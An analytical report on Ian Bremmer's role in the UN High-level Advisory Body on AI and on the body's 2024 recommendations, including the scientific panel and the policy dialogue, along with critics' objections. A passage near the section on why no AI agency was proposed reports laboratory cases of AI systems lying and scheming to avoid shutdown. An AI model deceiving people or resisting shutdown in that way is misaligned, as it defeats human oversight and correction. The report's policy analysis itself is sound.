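# Ian Bremmer and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence

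## Bremmer's role in the UN advisory body, 2023–2024

Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, was a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. He sat on its executive committee and was one of its two rapporteurs, the members who draft or present a group's findings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the body's 39 experts in October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The first two of the report's seven recommendations were an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments and others.

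Bremmer's field is politics rather than computer science. He holds a doctorate in political science from Stanford, according to his biography at Eurasia Group, the firm he founded and runs. Eurasia Group sells research and advice on political risk, meaning how politics may affect businesses and investors. He also founded GZERO Media, which covers international affairs for a general audience and which Eurasia Group's *World War 3 Not Imminent* calls "a Eurasia Group company". "G-zero" is Bremmer's term for a world without leadership, and Guterres borrowed it when the two appeared before the press in January 2024. Bremmer also writes a column for *Time*, hosts a weekly programme on US public television and teaches at Columbia University.

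### Why Guterres created the Advisory Body

Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, before the public excitement over chatbots. His Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, as summarised in the UN's *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed drawing its members from several sectors. Two of the body's purposes were to help more countries develop and use AI, and to correct the "lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions".

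Guterres launched the advisory body on 26 October 2023. In remarks released that day (UN, 2023), he argued that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise in AI, and that this could deepen global inequality. He also warned that malicious use could weaken trust in institutions and threaten democracy. He asked the body for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI to advance the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

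The Advisory Body was in a hurry because Guterres wanted its work to feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement setting out shared principles and commitments on digital technology. Governments were preparing the compact for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders on reforming international cooperation, due to take place at the UN in September 2024.

Under its terms of reference, which the UN reprinted in the final report, the Advisory Body was to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" but had no power to make decisions. A first report was due by 31 December 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024, and the second could include detailed plans for a new international agency. The terms also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of governments and industry. Donors, not the regular UN budget, funded the work.

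### How the UN chose the members

Guterres picked the members from government nominees and people who answered a public call for candidates. The call, published on the UN page *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, accepted self-nominations until 31 August 2023. The UN promised a balance of region, gender, age and discipline, and said it would judge candidates on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute".

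Twenty-eight civil society organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, signed Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter to Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. They objected that the call's three-week window left no time to organise joint nominations, and that the UN had not explained what "suitability" meant. They asked for six more weeks, published criteria and, afterwards, a published list of nominees. The complaint about criteria has some force, because nobody could tell from the three words in the call why Guterres would prefer one qualified candidate, Bremmer included, to another.

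Competition for places was heavy. A timeline in the slide deck that the UN also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* lists more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the UN's page about the Advisory Body mentions over 2,000 nominations. The figures could both be correct if some people received more than one nomination. The UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* contains an earlier plan for "up to 32 experts", but the terms of reference set the number at 38 plus a member secretary, 39 in total.

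Guterres named as co-chairs Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and James Manyika, then a senior vice president at Google. The other members listed in the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) include the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, two Chinese professors, a Franciscan ethicist and a Pakistani digital rights campaigner. Bremmer was one of three members listed under the United States.

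The UN describes the members as coming from 33 countries, and Guterres said half were from the global North and half from the South. The membership is much less geographically diverse by employer than by nationality. The list places Manyika under Zimbabwe, OpenAI's Mira Murati under Albania and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton under New Zealand, although all three worked for American companies.

### From launch to final report

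The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch. They divided into five working groups on opportunities, risks, interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. They met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December and published the interim report later that month. Manyika spoke of 400 meetings in just over two months "by one count". The UN's timeline lists more than 40 working group meetings, so he was presumably including smaller conversations.

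The interim report, issued by the UN (2023), set out five guiding principles:

1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest, which self-regulation by companies cannot secure alone.
3. Build AI governance together with data governance, and promote data commons (pools of data open to public use).
4. Make governance universal and networked, with governments, companies and civil society all taking part.
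5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states have already made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

These are broad enough that few governments would object to them. The more consequential choice was to list seven jobs that an international system would have to do without yet saying which institutions should do them, under the motto "form follows function". The jobs ranged from regular assessment of where AI is heading, through common standards and access to computing power, to emergency response and the enforcement of norms. An accompanying table roughly estimated how long each would take to set up, including six to twelve months for scientific assessment, two to three years for negotiating new norms, and three years for enforcement and verification.

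The first job on the list is the most relevant to Bremmer's role because it is an early form of the scientific panel. The interim report called for an independent, expert-led process "in a manner similar to the IPCC", perhaps reporting every six months. The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN-backed body that assesses climate research so that governments can negotiate from a common account of the evidence. But Manyika told reporters that most members felt they could not simply "copy and paste" an existing model.

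The members spent the first half of 2024 consulting. They presented the interim report to governments on 12 January and held further plenary meetings in Geneva (11–13 March) and Singapore (28–29 May), along with expert sessions and surveys. Manyika had also expected a consultation meeting in East Africa, most likely in Kenya, but all three in-person plenaries took place elsewhere. This was somewhat inconsistent with the group's complaint that African countries were absent from AI diplomacy. The final report came out on 19 September, weeks after the August deadline and three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus at the Summit of the Future.

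### What the members disagreed about

The best evidence of disagreement inside the group is the UN's near-verbatim transcript of a press encounter at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. A *Financial Times* reporter asked what the members had been arguing about, and Manyika gave three answers.

Members from the global North and South were divided, with those from the South tending to be optimistic about AI and worried about being left out of it. Some members wanted to begin with long-term risks and others with harms already occurring, though Manyika said this argument did not last long. Members also disagreed about how quickly to name institutions.

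Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford, gave details about the last of these. She recalled that some colleagues wanted to "put a marker down now, otherwise, nobody will care about the report". She had urged modesty because she thought it would be inappropriate, after about six weeks of meetings, to announce that they knew how to govern AI globally. Her side evidently prevailed in December, since the interim report proposed no institution.

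Guterres and Manyika both insisted that the discussions had not been "politicized", and Bremmer said that nobody had disputed the founding principles. These claims call for some caution because the members were sitting beside Guterres, who had appointed them, at an event meant to promote their work. Schaake described her own position, but the members did not otherwise say who had held which view. When another reporter asked whether they had discussed the military side of AI, Schaake answered only, "Everything has been discussed."

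Governments disagreed more than the experts did. In an interview two months later, Schaake (2024) pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China, differences between democracies and autocracies, and the gap between poorer states more concerned with access and states that can concentrate on regulation and investment.

### Member, executive committee member, rapporteur

Bremmer held three positions, and different sources mention different ones.

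Bremmer was a member of the advisory body from its first day. The UN's October 2023 list and the list in the interim report give him no other title.

Bremmer was also on the Executive Committee, which the terms of reference required to represent every stakeholder group. In *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, published the day the interim report appeared, Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues wrote that they felt privileged "to serve as the Advisory Body's Executive Committee". The four signatories were Bremmer, Schaake and the two co-chairs, and the full body had 39 members. Bremmer still had the title in October 2024, according to the author note under Bremmer and Schaake (2024).

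Bremmer's third position, "Co-Rapporteur", is the one usually given in his biographies. The UN lists both him and Schaake under that title in the membership annex of the final report. The terms of reference provide for co-chairs and an executive committee but do not mention rapporteurs, so there is no official description of the role. The two may have known each other professionally beforehand, since a GZERO Media item that predates the Advisory Body introduces Schaake as a Eurasia Group senior advisor. The item is not evidence that the tie continued.

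Outside that annex, sources are inconsistent about calling Bremmer a rapporteur. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as an ordinary member, with a biography about his firms and books. His own outlet, GZERO Media, varied in how it described him. The day before the release, its *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety* called him "one of the 39 experts". Its article on the release, *The UN unveils plan for AI*, disclosed that he had "served as a rapporteur". A week later, its *UN's first global framework for AI governance* (2024) called him "a member". Eurasia Group's biography and the Belfer Center's *Ian Bremmer* both use "rapporteur", and the latter dates the role to 2023–2024. Neither is wrong, but a reader of either could easily assume that he was the only rapporteur.

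The strongest claim about Bremmer's role comes from an American public radio programme. The World's *UN might soon have an intergovernmental panel on AI* introduced him as "the rapporteur who wrote the proposal" for the panel, on behalf of the Advisory Body. Rapporteurs draft, so he may well have drafted the text of the recommendation, but the claim does not hold up if it means that the panel was his idea. The interim report had proposed an assessment process modelled on the IPCC nine months before the final report, after discussion in working groups, and the UN's annex credits no passage to either rapporteur. The programme's use of "intergovernmental" was also imprecise, because it suggests a body that governments belong to, as they do to the IPCC, whereas the Advisory Body recommended a panel of independent experts serving in a personal capacity.

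### How far the report can be read as Bremmer's view

The Advisory Body addressed this question in a disclaimer at the front of the final report, nearly identical to the one in the interim report. The text "represents a majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and their employers did not endorse them. The disclaimer does not identify who disagreed or about what. In their introduction, the members added that the report "has many authors", meaning themselves and the outside experts and organisations they had consulted.

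A sentence in the report cannot be quoted as Bremmer's opinion, even if he drafted it, because a rapporteur writes down what the group will accept. His name in the annex is good evidence that he agreed with the general direction, and his two further posts make it likely that he had more influence on the wording than most members did. The official documents do not record how much more. The December 2023 article is somewhat better evidence of his views, but he wrote it with three co-authors, two of whom chaired the body whose work it was promoting. Only what he said and wrote in his own name can establish what he himself thought.

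## What the report recommended, and on what evidence

The Advisory Body argued in its final report that governments had many agreements on AI but no arrangement that covered the whole world. Governments, companies and international organisations had already adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles. Compliance was mostly voluntary, and people harmed by AI seldom had any remedy. The Advisory Body identified three gaps and made seven recommendations for closing them. Its evidence for the gaps is of mixed quality, and it had much less evidence that the recommendations would work.

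### Three gaps

The members saw a representation gap because most countries take no part in the main international initiatives on AI. They saw a coordination gap because those initiatives, and the UN's own agencies, work separately and could end up with incompatible rules. They saw an implementation gap because governments and companies make commitments without following through, and because many countries lack the skills, computing power and data to benefit from AI at all.

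The members' evidence for the coordination gap was a UN inventory. It listed 27 UN instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, in areas such as human rights and trade. A further 29 documents dealt specifically with AI, and none was binding. This is decent evidence that the UN had responded piecemeal.

The case for the implementation gap is weaker. The members' most striking figure was that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters. But they acknowledged in a footnote that most such clusters lack graphics processors, the chips used for advanced AI, so the ranking is only a rough proxy. They offered little on accountability beyond peer pressure, peer learning and closer engagement with companies and civil society.

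### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The members supported the representation gap with a count, which became the best-known number in the report. They took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
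- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit in Britain (2023)
- a G7 ministers' statement on AI (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Of the other 68, 44 had joined only one or two. The countries that had joined none were very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups.

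| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others (includes the US and Canada) | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The first half of the finding is close to circular, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have joined it. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on which initiatives were counted. The advisory body's members excluded the three with the widest reach: two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

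They also excluded regional agreements, and did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The African Union released a continental AI strategy in July 2024 (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). An African government could therefore have helped shape that strategy and still appear among the 118.

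The count shows that by mid-2024, 118 governments had joined none of seven prominent agreements made outside the UN. Many retellings overstate this. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) says 118 countries are missing from global AI governance discussions "altogether", and a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) also describes them as "missing altogether". Both are wrong, because all of these countries have seats in the General Assembly. Bremmer also used the figure when he argued for the report.

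The count of 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives is also out of date. The members had warned that their analysis would probably be outdated within months. Eighty-eight countries signed a declaration at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). By 24 February the total had reached 91, according to Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). Only 75 countries had joined any of the original seven initiatives, so some of the 118 must have signed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still uses the old count to describe the current situation. It also cites a newer index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety.

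The underlying complaint could still be right. Okolo and Raji reach a similar conclusion from a review of research and policy, without relying on this count. They find that the OECD principles, the Global Partnership and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without most of the Global Majority, their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. They also trace the exclusion to weak education systems, poor internet access and the cost of computing, which inviting these countries to more meetings would not fix.

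The members gave two reasons why countries' absence matters. It is unfair, since AI affects people whose governments had no say in the rules. It also makes the rules less effective, because partial coverage can allow a race to the bottom on safety and a small group can overlook problems that matter elsewhere. Even among the countries that took part, participation was inconsistent. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later.

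### What the experts told the Advisory Body

Much of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. The office of Guterres's technology envoy ran two surveys for the members, one on risks and one on opportunities.

The risk survey ran from 13 to 25 May 2024 and drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. They rated their concern, on a five-point scale, that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. Respondents then rated 14 kinds of harm. The shares who were concerned or very concerned were highest for these:

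- damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation (78%)
- use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%)
- inequality from concentrated control of the technology (74%)
- malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups (72%)

Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions among several systems were the only harms that worried fewer than half of the respondents. Among respondents, 74% thought technical change would accelerate, and 89% thought adoption would.

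The differences between groups support the members' argument better than the headline figures do. Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about inaccurate AI output in critical fields such as medicine (an average of 3.88, against 3.53) and about unintended autonomous actions (3.28, against 2.95). Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, with the largest gap on human rights violations. People who train or develop AI were slightly less concerned than others about most of the harms. If worries vary between groups, a panel drawn from a few countries could well set different priorities from a global panel. But the regional samples were small, with 30 respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe.

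The opportunity survey was smaller and asked only about possible positive effects. It ran from 9 to 21 August 2024, and about 120 of the more than 1,000 people invited replied (roughly 12%). Around 70% of respondents thought AI likely to have a major positive effect on scientific discovery in richer countries within three years, but only 28% expected this in poorer ones. For progress on the UN's development goals, the figures were 46% and 21%. Only respondents who reported relevant knowledge answered about poorer countries, so those percentages are based on just 53 to 65 people, depending on the question.

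Survey respondents rated 13 barriers to using AI in poorer countries. They rated weak communications infrastructure and lack of computing power highest, and lack of international governance and standards lowest, though it still scored 3.71 out of 5. This result fits poorly with the report's emphasis on governance, because it supports spending on capacity more strongly than it supports new forums. The survey closed less than a month before the report came out, so it probably did more to illustrate the recommendations than to shape them.

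The members also held online discussions, called "deep dives", with more than 500 experts. The report gives the number of discussions as 18, but its annex lists 19. Those listed covered 15 subjects, including children, agriculture, faith, armed conflict and the future of work. More than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent over 250 written submissions. According to the UN, more than 2,000 people took part in the consultations overall.

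This is a serious effort for a body with only a year. It shows that concern about AI was common among informed people in many countries, and that they did not all worry about the same harms. Free-text answers and open discussions are a good way to find problems that a committee has missed.

The survey percentages do not describe AI experts in general, because the envoy's office built both invitation lists from its own contacts and those of the body's members, and then added others. For the risk survey, it found some of these additional people through referrals from early respondents. The lists included people who had attended the deep dives, so the surveys and the discussions are not independent. Half of the risk respondents were nationals of countries in the Western group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 member states. The body's members called the sample "strong, balanced", but it was balanced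 only between Western nationals and everyone else.

Someone can be very concerned about an unlikely disaster, so a level of concern is not a probability, and nobody can check a rating of 4 out of 5 against what happened over the following 18 months. The concerns experts report also depend on the question and on who is surveyed. Harm to labour ranked twelfth out of 14 in the UN's survey, but labour market disruption was among the top concerns in a later survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

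Neither survey tested the recommendations, which is the most important limit of the evidence. Respondents rated harms, benefits and barriers, but not whether a UN panel or a twice-yearly meeting would help. The case for those proposals rests on the members' judgement and on comparisons with older institutions.

### The scientific panel

The members reasoned that governments could not agree on rules while they disagreed about the facts, and that the companies running expensive AI laboratories knew far more than anyone else.

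They suggested a panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts from a range of disciplines, chosen through the same mix of nominations as the Advisory Body and balanced by region and gender. The panel would run for an initial three to five years, meet mostly online with perhaps two in-person plenaries a year, and set up working groups with outside academics.

It would have three kinds of output:

1. An annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, setting out where scientists agree and where they need more research.
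2. Quarterly digests on areas where AI could help with the development goals, particularly those that commercial research neglects.
3. Ad hoc reports on emerging issues, such as a new risk or a serious gap in governance.

An annual cycle is slow for AI, and half as frequent as the interim report had suggested, so the panel would use ad hoc reports to respond to anything urgent. Its main job would be to gather and explain existing work, including the scientific report on advanced AI that the British government had commissioned, and it might not do research of its own. Besides the IPCC, the members now cited other precedents, such as the UN's committee on atomic radiation, and again did not want to copy any of them. The IPCC comparison still drew objections.

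The members clearly wanted the panel to be independent but were vague about how to protect that independence. The panel would reach its own findings and conclusions, with support from UN staff. A powerful steering committee would set the research agenda, allocate resources and review the panel's output, but the members did not specify who would appoint it. The Secretary-General would decide whether to extend the panel's life. The outline also contains no rule on conflicts of interest, a real omission because many leading AI experts work for AI companies or take money from them.

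Another weakness is that the members proposed no power for the panel to obtain information from AI companies, even though they wanted it to correct the imbalance of information between those companies and everyone else. The panel would depend on published research and whatever companies chose to share.

### The policy dialogue

The policy dialogue would take place twice a year alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and cities in the Global South, which would save money and spare small delegations extra travel. One session might focus on opportunities and the other on risks.

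Each session would have two parts. Governments would lead the first and present their national approaches. The second would draw on outside expertise, especially from technology companies and civil society. The members left open whether all 193 states would attend everything or a rotating, regionally balanced group would handle some items. A smaller group could have a more focused discussion, but it would bring back some of the exclusion the members criticized.

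Governments would also use the dialogue to "voluntarily" share information about AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The members compared this to the way governments exchange information on nuclear safety and disease outbreaks. Many failures would fall outside the definition, including a dangerous one that a company contained by itself. Governments would also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents that embarrassed them. Voluntary sharing might still build habits and contacts that help in a crisis, which was one of the members' stated aims.

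The advisory body's members meant the two proposals to work together. The panel's annual survey of risks would help set the dialogue's agenda, and governments would discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate", much as climate negotiators use the IPCC's. That wording lets governments ignore a report they dislike. The members did not intend the dialogue to make binding rules, and they considered global governance of every aspect of AI both impossible and undesirable. They argued that the UN should host the dialogue because countries with very different political systems already meet there.

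Governments later created versions of both. UN News (2026) reported that the new panel's findings would be presented at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

### The other five recommendations

3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify where new ones are needed. The main standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, without agreeing on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean. The members did not want the UN to write yet more standards.

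4. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally at least one or two in each region. The centres would train officials and researchers, and would share computing power and data with people working on local problems.

5. A global fund for AI would pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that cannot obtain them otherwise. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, partly in kind, which they reckoned at under 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Raising it could be hard: companies had given an existing UN development fund just $83,155 since 2017.

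6. A global AI data framework would set common principles for the data used to train AI, including where it comes from and who may use it. It would rely on tools such as model contracts and data trusts, in which trustees manage access on behalf of the data's owners. It would not create new legal rights over data.

7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's agencies. Much of its staff could come on loan from those agencies. It would concentrate on civilian uses of AI.

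Military AI is largely absent from the seven recommendations. Elsewhere in the report, the members wrote that AI should not automate decisions to kill and urged governments to act on Guterres's call to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but none of the recommendations would advance either aim.

### Why the members did not propose an AI agency

The members considered the new international agency that their terms of reference had allowed for, and decided against it for the time being.

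The advisory body's members had mostly practical reasons for not recommending an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. After the consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Feedback on the interim report had included the legal point that countries would need to agree on treaty obligations before an agency could enforce them. Some of those consulted still asked for a body with "muscle and teeth".

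The members also doubted the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which countries receive help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting safeguards against making weapons. This works partly because nuclear programmes need specific materials, are expensive and are hard to hide. AI has no comparable material for inspectors to track, and private companies control much of it. The members found looser arrangements more promising in some respects. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, sets rules against money laundering without a treaty, and relies on peer review and the damage to a country's reputation if it fails to comply.

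They did name developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency might then set safety norms, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Governments would decide whether to start one.

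The members warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, but they recommended, in effect, keeping watch. They saw this tension and did not resolve it. The scientific panel would commission research on the question, and the policy dialogue would share news of incidents. But the members attached no measurements to their thresholds and gave nobody the job of declaring that AI had crossed one.

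This vagueness already matters, because the report gives governments no way to decide whether recent findings amount to "the prospect of uncontrollable" AI. In 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI documented laboratory cases of AI systems lying and scheming to avoid being shut down, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. These findings bear directly on control, which two years earlier was one of the risks that least worried the UN's respondents.

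## Bremmer's arguments for the report, and the objections

Bremmer called for a scientific panel on AI two months before Guterres appointed him, in *The AI power paradox* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI. The essay proposed three institutions, and the panel was the only one of the three that the Advisory Body later recommended.

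### "The AI Power Paradox"

The paradox in the title is that AI gets harder to govern as it gets more powerful. Governments and companies want it too badly to pause its development, it changes faster than legislators can act, and software is easy to copy or steal. A handful of companies understand the most advanced systems better than any regulator. Bremmer calls this order "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold powers that once belonged to states.

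The authors took their model from finance. Bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, look for weaknesses that could spread through the whole financial system, and try to fix them without stopping growth. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the same for AI and called it "technoprudentialism". They proposed that governance should be:

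- precautionary: prevent harms that might be irreversible, and make developers show that their systems are safe
- agile: change the rules as the technology changes
- inclusive: let technology companies attend summits and sign agreements, while states keep the final say
- impermeable: cover every country and the whole supply chain, with easy entry and costly exit
- targeted: use different tools for different risks, and give regulators direct access to important models

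The scientific panel would establish the facts. A second arrangement, between the United States and China, would draw on arms control, with a third party policing agreed limits, possibly by monitoring advanced chips and data centres. The last institution, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to crises. If somebody put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

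*The AI power paradox* identifies a weakness in the arms control idea. A trained model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to build, so governments can do little to stop it spreading. Inspecting data centres might slow the development of new models but would not recall those that had already spread. Bremmer did not expect quick success. In a video with the same title, he called the US–China arrangement the hardest piece to put together. He wanted officials and companies to start talking so that they would have something ready when the first crisis came.

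### What reached the report

| Proposal in the 2023 essay | In the report's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel inspired by the IPCC | Yes, made up of independent experts |
| Flexible institutions | Yes, a small office and several networks |
| Companies as signatories to agreements | No, but they would contribute to the policy dialogue |
| US–China limits with outside monitoring | No |
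| Stability board to handle crises | No, only voluntary sharing of incidents |
| Developers must show that systems are safe | No |
| Costs for leaving or staying out | No |

The essay's proposals that survive in the report need only governments' consent, and nearly all those that involved compulsion are missing. Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that most countries would depend on a few rich states and corporations for advanced AI, but proposed no institution to help them. The Advisory Body recommended a fund and a training network for this purpose.

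Others besides Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted a panel like the IPCC. Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024 that he had seen many discussions of something similar, in the media and in other meetings.

Parts of the stability board proposal lasted a little longer. In their December 2023 article, Bremmer and colleagues wrote that the world would need to respond to destabilising incidents as central banks respond to financial crises, and mentioned "even enforcement action". Nine months later, the report's recommendations included neither idea, except in a discussion of what a future agency might do.

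Bremmer gave a political reason when he chaired a UN panel on the report on 21 September 2024. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), he said that governments "were not ready to approve" an agency. Artigas, who had just explained that an agency would take too long to build, replied, "I don't know." Bremmer also said that the United States and China would need arms control agreements on AI, but called this a separate subject. He was promoting the part of the essay's larger scheme that governments might accept, and had apparently not given up the rest.

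At Davos, according to the UN transcript, Bremmer said his "biggest concern" was that AI would transform human beings within a few years. He predicted that people would keep assistants trained on their own data switched on all the time, become "hybrids", and change more than social media had changed them. He had named a different but compatible worry when the essay came out, telling readers of GZERO Media that "the real catastrophic threat" was people using AI tools for malicious or unintended purposes. None of the seven recommendations deals specifically with what personal assistants do to their users, though the scientific panel could study it. His remedy at Davos was to base the technology on principles in the UN Charter, but those principles don't specify how a company should design an assistant.

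### Shared facts before rules

Bremmer's most consistent argument is that governments cannot agree on rules until they agree on the facts. In the 2023 video, he compared the people working on AI to people touching different parts of an elephant. In October 2024, Bremmer and Schaake argued that the IPCC's evidence had ended serious debate over whether to address climate change, leaving only the question of how. They expected an AI panel to provide the same kind of foundation.

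Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, doubted the comparison. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, pointed out that climate scientists can make projections from a vast store of observations, while most of the data about AI is unavailable or unknown except to a relatively small group of experts. He concluded that the field was far from ready for centralised governance.

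Kerry reviewed a draft that leaked in July 2024, not the published report. But several of the phrases he criticised are also in the final text, including the assertion that the need for global governance is "irrefutable".

Bremmer's side can reasonably reply that if a few companies hold most of the knowledge, everyone else has more reason to pool what they can find out, and that a panel that publishes assessments does not centralise governance. But without the direct access to models that the 2023 essay wanted for regulators, the panel cannot assess what companies keep secret. Kerry's point is therefore a stronger objection to the report than to the essay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since identified private concentration of data and computing power as a problem for global governance, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration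 But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

Bremmer was also imprecise about the kind of panel he was defending. He and Schaake called it "a similar intergovernmental panel", although the Advisory Body had recommended independent experts. He had used the name "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" in 2023 and may have kept it. The difference matters because governments have more reason to accept findings from a body they belong to, but they also get more chances to delay or soften them. Manyika wanted an AI panel to differ from the IPCC for another reason. At the September panel he said that it would have to work in "real-time", since the world could not wait seven years for a report.

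Climate change is also an awkward precedent for the claim that shared facts lead to action. Bremmer and Schaake acknowledged in the same article that climate summits had not produced enough action. A few weeks earlier, Bremmer had told Guterres that powerful actors were trying to stop people from even talking about climate change, which suggests that the IPCC had not settled the matter. A weaker version of the argument holds up. Agreed facts remove one obstacle to a deal, but they leave the conflicts of interest in place.

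### Why the UN

Bremmer and his three co-authors wrote in December 2023 that only the UN had the "inclusive legitimacy" to organise a global response. He went further when he introduced the podcast version of his interview with Guterres, GZERO Media's *UN Secretary-General António Guterres on AI, Security Council reform, and global conflicts*. He called the UN the only international body able to address AI's opportunities and risks "both safely and equitably" without hindering innovation. His television programme broadcast the interview on 20 September 2024 (PBS, *Can the UN Lead on AI?*, 2024).

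Kerry preferred overlapping groups of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers, which he called networks. Small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than 193 states with very different interests, and if one group stalls, others can carry on. His examples included the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the new national safety institutes and the British-commissioned scientific report. He wanted the UN to focus on helping poorer countries gain access to AI. He supported global cooperation but distinguished it from global governance.

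Others expected something similar whatever the UN did. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast that several institutions with overlapping jobs, rather than one, would govern AI.

Kerry's case is strong on speed, and the Advisory Body's own survey of barriers to using AI supports his priorities for the UN. His case is weaker on consent, because countries outside the G7 had no vote on its code, excellent as that code may be. The disagreement is narrower than Kerry's word "superstructure" suggests, because the Advisory Body described its plan as networked and Artigas said the UN was not the right place to regulate AI globally. Bremmer can fairly claim that no other organisation has a membership comparable to the UN's, but he offered no evidence that the UN would govern AI more safely than the smaller groups, which were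 already doing much of the technical work.

Bremmer supported the case for the UN with a figure that he misstated in print. He and Schaake wrote that 118 countries were party to "no AI governance framework at all", but the report's count covered only seven initiatives from outside the UN. The error was probably not one newspaper's editing slip, because the Philippine Star (2024) printed the same claim as a sentence of its own. Bremmer had been more careful in the September interview, where he spoke of "seven major efforts".

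Kerry objected to the count. He thought it natural for G7 countries to lead, since AI had advanced furthest there, and he named 19 countries from the Global South, including Kenya, India and Brazil, that were taking part in at least one group. This shows that the smaller groups were not closed to poorer countries, but it does little to help the many others that had joined none.

Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, made a more hostile argument in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. She also worked from the July draft, and saw "a backroom UN power grab" that could give China and other autocracies more control over AI. She complained that the main proposals had appeared in drafts of the Global Digital Compact while the members were still debating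 them, and that the UN had ignored most of the feedback it received.

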